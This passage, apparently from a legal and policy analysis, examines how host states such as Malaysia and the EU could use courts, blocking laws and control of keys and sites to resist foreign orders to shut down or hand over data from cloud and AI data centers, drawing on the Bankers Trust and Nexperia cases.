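A foreign branch can't defend itself by claiming a separate nationality, because it is legally the same company as its parent. On January 8, 1986, Reagan froze the Libyan government's property, including property held by "overseas branches of U.S. persons". The Libyan Arab Foreign Bank then had $131.5 million in the London branch of Bankers Trust, a New York bank. The Libyan bank claimed another $161.4 million because Bankers Trust should have moved that sum from New York to London at 2 p.m. on the day of the freeze. The order came at 4:10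 p.m., according to *Freezing Foreign Bank Accounts*, an article on the case.

Bankers Trust argued that American law prohibited it from paying. It also argued that a sum this large could move in dollars only through New York's electronic clearing systems, where the payment would be illegal. The Libyan bank replied that Britain had imposed no freeze and that Bankers Trust owed the money in London.

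An English judge, Christopher Staughton, ruled for the Libyan bank on both sums in September 1987. According to *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Co* (1988), a case note, he concluded that English law governed the London account and that New York law probably governed the rest of the arrangement. An English court will excuse a payment that is illegal in the place where it must be made, but this one was due in London. Staughton described a depositor's right to cash as "fundamental", so Bankers Trust could pay in banknotes without doing anything in New York.

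The US Treasury then reportedly gave Bankers Trust a license to pay, so the bank did not have to choose between the two legal systems. Another English judge largely followed Staughton's reasoning in a similar suit against Manufacturers Hanover Trust.

This is the strongest precedent for a customer of an American branch, but it involved a debt. If the Malaysian data center were a branch and cut off the bank, a Malaysian court could award damages and seize the chips if the operator did not pay. The court could not restore the bank's account if only engineers in Seattle had the passwords. A bank shut out of the electronic payment system can still pay a debt in banknotes, but a cloud customer can't use a service without the software that runs it.

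### Nexperia

The Dutch dispute over Nexperia is the most recent of these cases and the only one with a Chinese owner. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech was on the U.S. Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 threatened to extend its restrictions to Nexperia.

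**The Dutch intervention.** On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, unused since 1952. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of chips, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). It barred Nexperia and 30 subsidiaries, branches and offices worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*. The order could last no more than a year, according to *Government intervention* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

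The minister accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech, of improperly transferring product assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. Separately, members of Nexperia's board complained about him to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that investigates how companies are run. In October the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

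The court's announcement, Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, states that this was not expropriation. Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but has lost its majority of the votes while the case continues. The court also says that the minister's order played no part in its decision, and its measures stayed in force when the minister suspended that order.

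China called the Dutch order unlawful and restricted exports from all of Nexperia's Chinese sites. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from a packaging plant in Dongguan, the head of its Chinese business told Yicai in *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The restrictions therefore soon left carmakers short of chips.

As part of their trade deal, China then promised the United States that exports from the plants would resume. On November 19 Karremans suspended his order, calling China's steps "a show of goodwill" in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). China's restriction therefore helped get the order suspended, but it did not reinstate Zhang or restore Wingtech's votes.

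By then the Chinese companies had stopped following Nijmegen's instructions. Nexperia (2026) accused their managers of opening unauthorized bank accounts, refusing payments to other Nexperia companies and misappropriating corporate seals, the stamps that make company documents binding in China. These are one side's allegations, but the Enterprise Chamber also found that a rift had severely disrupted production. By September 2026 the Chinese business had built its own supply chain and reopened the Dongguan plant.

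On February 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. It also saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy because of the coming sanctions, without internal consultation.

In May Wingtech sued in a Chinese court in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control of Nexperia. In August the court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, along with their stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports that in November the court barred six parties from selling Nexperia shares or disposing of certain intellectual property. The same week, Nexperia said it had filed suit in Amsterdam against Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own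 Chinese companies. The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports, citing Wingtech, that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion.

The Enterprise Chamber ruled again on November 11, 2026. Wingtech must withdraw two of its Chinese claims and may not use the latest Dongguan order to stop Nexperia from selling assets or finding a long-term solution, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the fines for disobedience could reach €300 million. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

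The court-appointed officials are now asking whether investors would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials had proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders took control of the rest. The officials deny trying to divide the company and say Wingtech has already separated the Chinese business in practice. They also say that returning control to Wingtech would threaten Nexperia's survival because of export controls in several countries.

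As of mid-November 2026 neither side had prevailed. The Netherlands controlled the headquarters and the votes, while Wingtech controlled the Chinese plants. For Malaysia, the case shows that a host state can take control from a foreign owner without taking its shares, and that the home state can retaliate through the parts of the business on its own territory. Nexperia could add packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace Dongguan's, but a data center would have much less time to replace its administrator accounts.

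### European laws that forbid obedience

Courts ruled for the host state in Fruehauf, Sensor and the Libyan case without relying on a special law against foreign orders. The European Union now has several such laws, but each covers only part of the problem.

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign judgment or agency decision demanding personal data "may only be recognised or enforceable in any manner" if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article still allows transfers on the regulation's other grounds, including narrow exceptions for important public interests and legal claims. A company served with a CLOUD Act warrant for a French customer's emails could try to rely on one of these grounds, but the warrant alone would not be enough.

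A company that transfers data unlawfully risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider could cite that risk when asking an American judge to cancel the warrant. But there appears to be no public case of a European regulator fining a cloud company for obeying an American warrant, so the judge might doubt that the provider would be fined.

Article 48 of the GDPR usually doesn't cover model weights unless they contain personal data. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, partly fills that gap. It requires cloud providers to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with European law. Without an international agreement, a provider may comply with a foreign order for such data only if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions,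 such as review by a court. Neither article would stop a provider from closing a customer's account.

### The blocking statute

The EU's blocking statute of 1996 is more relevant to a shutdown. It forbids European companies from complying with particular American laws, denies effect to foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies recover losses that the laws cause. A company that would suffer serious harm by refusing to comply can ask the European Commission for an exemption.

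The statute was originally a response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. After President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the EU extended the statute to the sanctions he reinstated, as the law firm Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021) explains. One of the few cases to test the statute involved Pipe Survey International, a Dutch company that had agreed to inspect pipelines in Iran and suspended the work because of the sanctions. A Rotterdam court ruled on April 1, 2020 that the risk of sanctions alone did not excuse the suspension, according to Tehran Bureau's *Dutch court finds “force majeure” argument inadmissible*.

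A case about telephone and internet service is more relevant to data centers. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank under American sanctions. Telekom's group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a company may normally end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying American sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. If it cannot, a court must still consider whether forcing it to continue the contract would cause it disproportionate losses.

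That last condition favors the companies with the most to lose in America, including every large cloud provider. Most big European companies left Iran despite the statute. The statute covers only the laws on its list, and the EU does not appear to have added the American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, although the European Parliament has called for it to do so.

If the EU listed those sanctions, Microsoft's European subsidiaries would have a legal duty to ignore them. But the statute would not bind the parent in Washington State, which could still stop supplying the subsidiaries.

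### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed rules that would affect which suppliers governments buy from. Henna Virkkunen, the commission's vice-president for technology, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Chavez describes four assurance levels for cloud and AI services. The lowest requires infrastructure in the EU, and the highest requires control of the full supply chain without interference from outside the EU. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, which would sometimes mean replacing a foreign service with a European one.

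The proposal is based on the idea that an American order has no effect on a provider the United States cannot command. It does not claim to cancel the orders themselves. The European Parliament and the member governments still have to approve it. The requirements Chavez describes are for government agencies, so a private bank could keep its American provider. He also notes that the commission could certify some providers from outside Europe.

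Chavez, who used to work on public policy for Google's cloud business, doubts that European ownership would achieve much, because a European service may still depend on American chips, software and updates. His objection is strong for shutdowns but weaker for data, because his own account suggests that American legal process reaches whatever an American company can reach. A European provider with no American company in its systems and no business in the United States would be hard to target with a warrant.

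### Measures that slow a cutoff and measures that stop one

Cloud companies have responded with services they call sovereign clouds, which give local people more control. These services differ greatly in how much a foreign parent company can still do.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has separate management, but its parent company is still American. Amazon plans to move from employing EU residents there to employing only EU citizens. Google also offers clouds that local partners run. In France, for example, the defense company Thales controls S3NS, which runs a cloud on Google's technology. An American order to Google could stop further software from reaching S3NS, but it would not make the French staff switch off the software they already had.

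| Measure | Against handing over data | Against a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Local directors | Can refuse to help, but headquarters may not need them | Delay it if the order has to go through them |
| Customer holds the only key | Keeps stored files unreadable | No help |
| Local staff hold the only administrator accounts | The parent cannot copy files itself | Prevent a sudden cutoff until updates or parts run out |
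| Copy of the code in a third country | No help | Lets others try to restart the service |
| Site with no outside connection | Prevents remote copying | Prevents a remote cutoff, but the software ages |

Microsoft's copy of its code in Switzerland is one of the slower remedies. European partners would need to find servers, learn to operate a very large system and move customers onto it, possibly without help from the engineers who wrote it. That could take months if they had not rehearsed it, so the copy would help a government rebuild its email but wouldn't keep a hospital's records available the morning after a cutoff. The United States might also argue that its export controls still cover the copy.

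Local directors are useful only if the company needs their agreement. In Fruehauf the French directors mattered because the parent could not run the factory from Detroit. Directors who supervise a sales office while the parent operates the data center's machines can refuse very little.

A disconnected site is the only arrangement in the table that prevents both remote copying and a remote cutoff. It is also the least convenient, since staff have to carry in updates and the customer loses access to the provider's newest services. The site still depends on its supplier for replacement chips and may need to renew software licenses, so a shutdown order would take effect over months or years, as shortages develop.

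### Who holds the keys in Malaysia

Malaysian law protects the bank in the example more than it protects the AI developer. The central bank requires banks that use cloud services to keep control of their customers' information, including the management of encryption keys. The Financial Services Act 2013 makes it a crime for anyone with access to a bank customer's records to disclose them without permission, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 10 million ringgit (more than $2 million). The ban covers the operator's staff as well as the bank's.

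If the bank follows the central bank's rule and keeps the only encryption key, its stored files are safe from an order to the parent company, but records being processed are not. No comparable secrecy law protects the AI developer's model weights, which are exposed whenever the model runs unless the developer uses confidential computing.

Malaysia's Computer Crimes Act 1997 applies to people of any nationality, anywhere, who interfere with a computer in Malaysia. An engineer in Seattle or Shenzhen who copies the bank's files or wipes a machine there might therefore commit a Malaysian crime. She would have a good defense if her access was authorized. The subsidiary's board could weaken that defense, preferably before changing the passwords, by formally withdrawing headquarters' permission.

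Malaysia could not arrest her abroad, but it could charge her if she visited, or prosecute a local employee who helped.

### Who controls the site and the power

Malaysia could stop the home state from redirecting the chips by having the site's electricity or network connection cut. The Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 also lets the government take temporary control of licensed services in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. This power is the closest Malaysian parallel to the Dutch minister's order.

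Malaysia might be able to prevent a remote shutdown by cutting only the data center's link to headquarters, if local staff had their own accounts and the software did not need regular approval from the parent's servers. Cutting the power would not help. If the parent had already locked the machines, technicians could probably erase them and install other software. That would restore most of the computing capacity, but not the bank's service or any files whose encryption keys were abroad.

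A Malaysian court could also intervene as the French court did. Under the Companies Act 2016, a minority shareholder can ask a judge to regulate a company's affairs if the majority is oppressing the minority. But a subsidiary wholly owned by its parent has no minority shareholders. The act requires a private company to have at least one director who lives in Malaysia, and directors must act in the company's best interests. The parent can usually replace directors by a simple vote, so the resident director might have only a few days to act.

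Malaysia does not appear to have a general blocking statute. Its government has repeatedly said that it recognizes only sanctions imposed by the United Nations, but that policy does not by itself forbid companies from obeying American ones. The bank could still sue for breach of contract. Malaysian judges often consult English precedents, and Staughton's reasoning would help the bank, since the contract requires the subsidiary to provide its service in Malaysia, where doing so is legal.

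### What the home state can still do remotely

The home state has a timing advantage because an engineer at headquarters can suspend the bank's account in minutes, while even an urgent court application takes hours or days. The most effective Malaysian measures are therefore those the subsidiary adopts in advance, such as local accounts, tested backups and a way to disconnect headquarters without stopping the service.

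Once Malaysia has cut the connection, neither home state can access the site remotely, but either can still make it harder to run. The United States could ban sales of new chips and parts to the site, block paid software support, or put the subsidiary on a sanctions list, which would make banks reluctant to handle its dollar payments. China could stop the parent from sending money, software and staff. Beijing would have less control over replacements for American chips, but it could restrict other equipment the site buys from Chinese suppliers, as it restricted Nexperia's exports from Dongguan.

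A home state could also use files it had obtained earlier. Any copy of the bank's records that an engineer had taken to headquarters, and any model weights in the parent's backups, would remain after the connection was gone. Malaysia could respond only with a lawsuit or a diplomatic protest.

Malaysia may also decide not to refuse. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips, after Washington complained that some were reaching China through Southeast Asia. A government that wants more of those chips for its data centers would hesitate to seize control of an American company's site over one customer's account.
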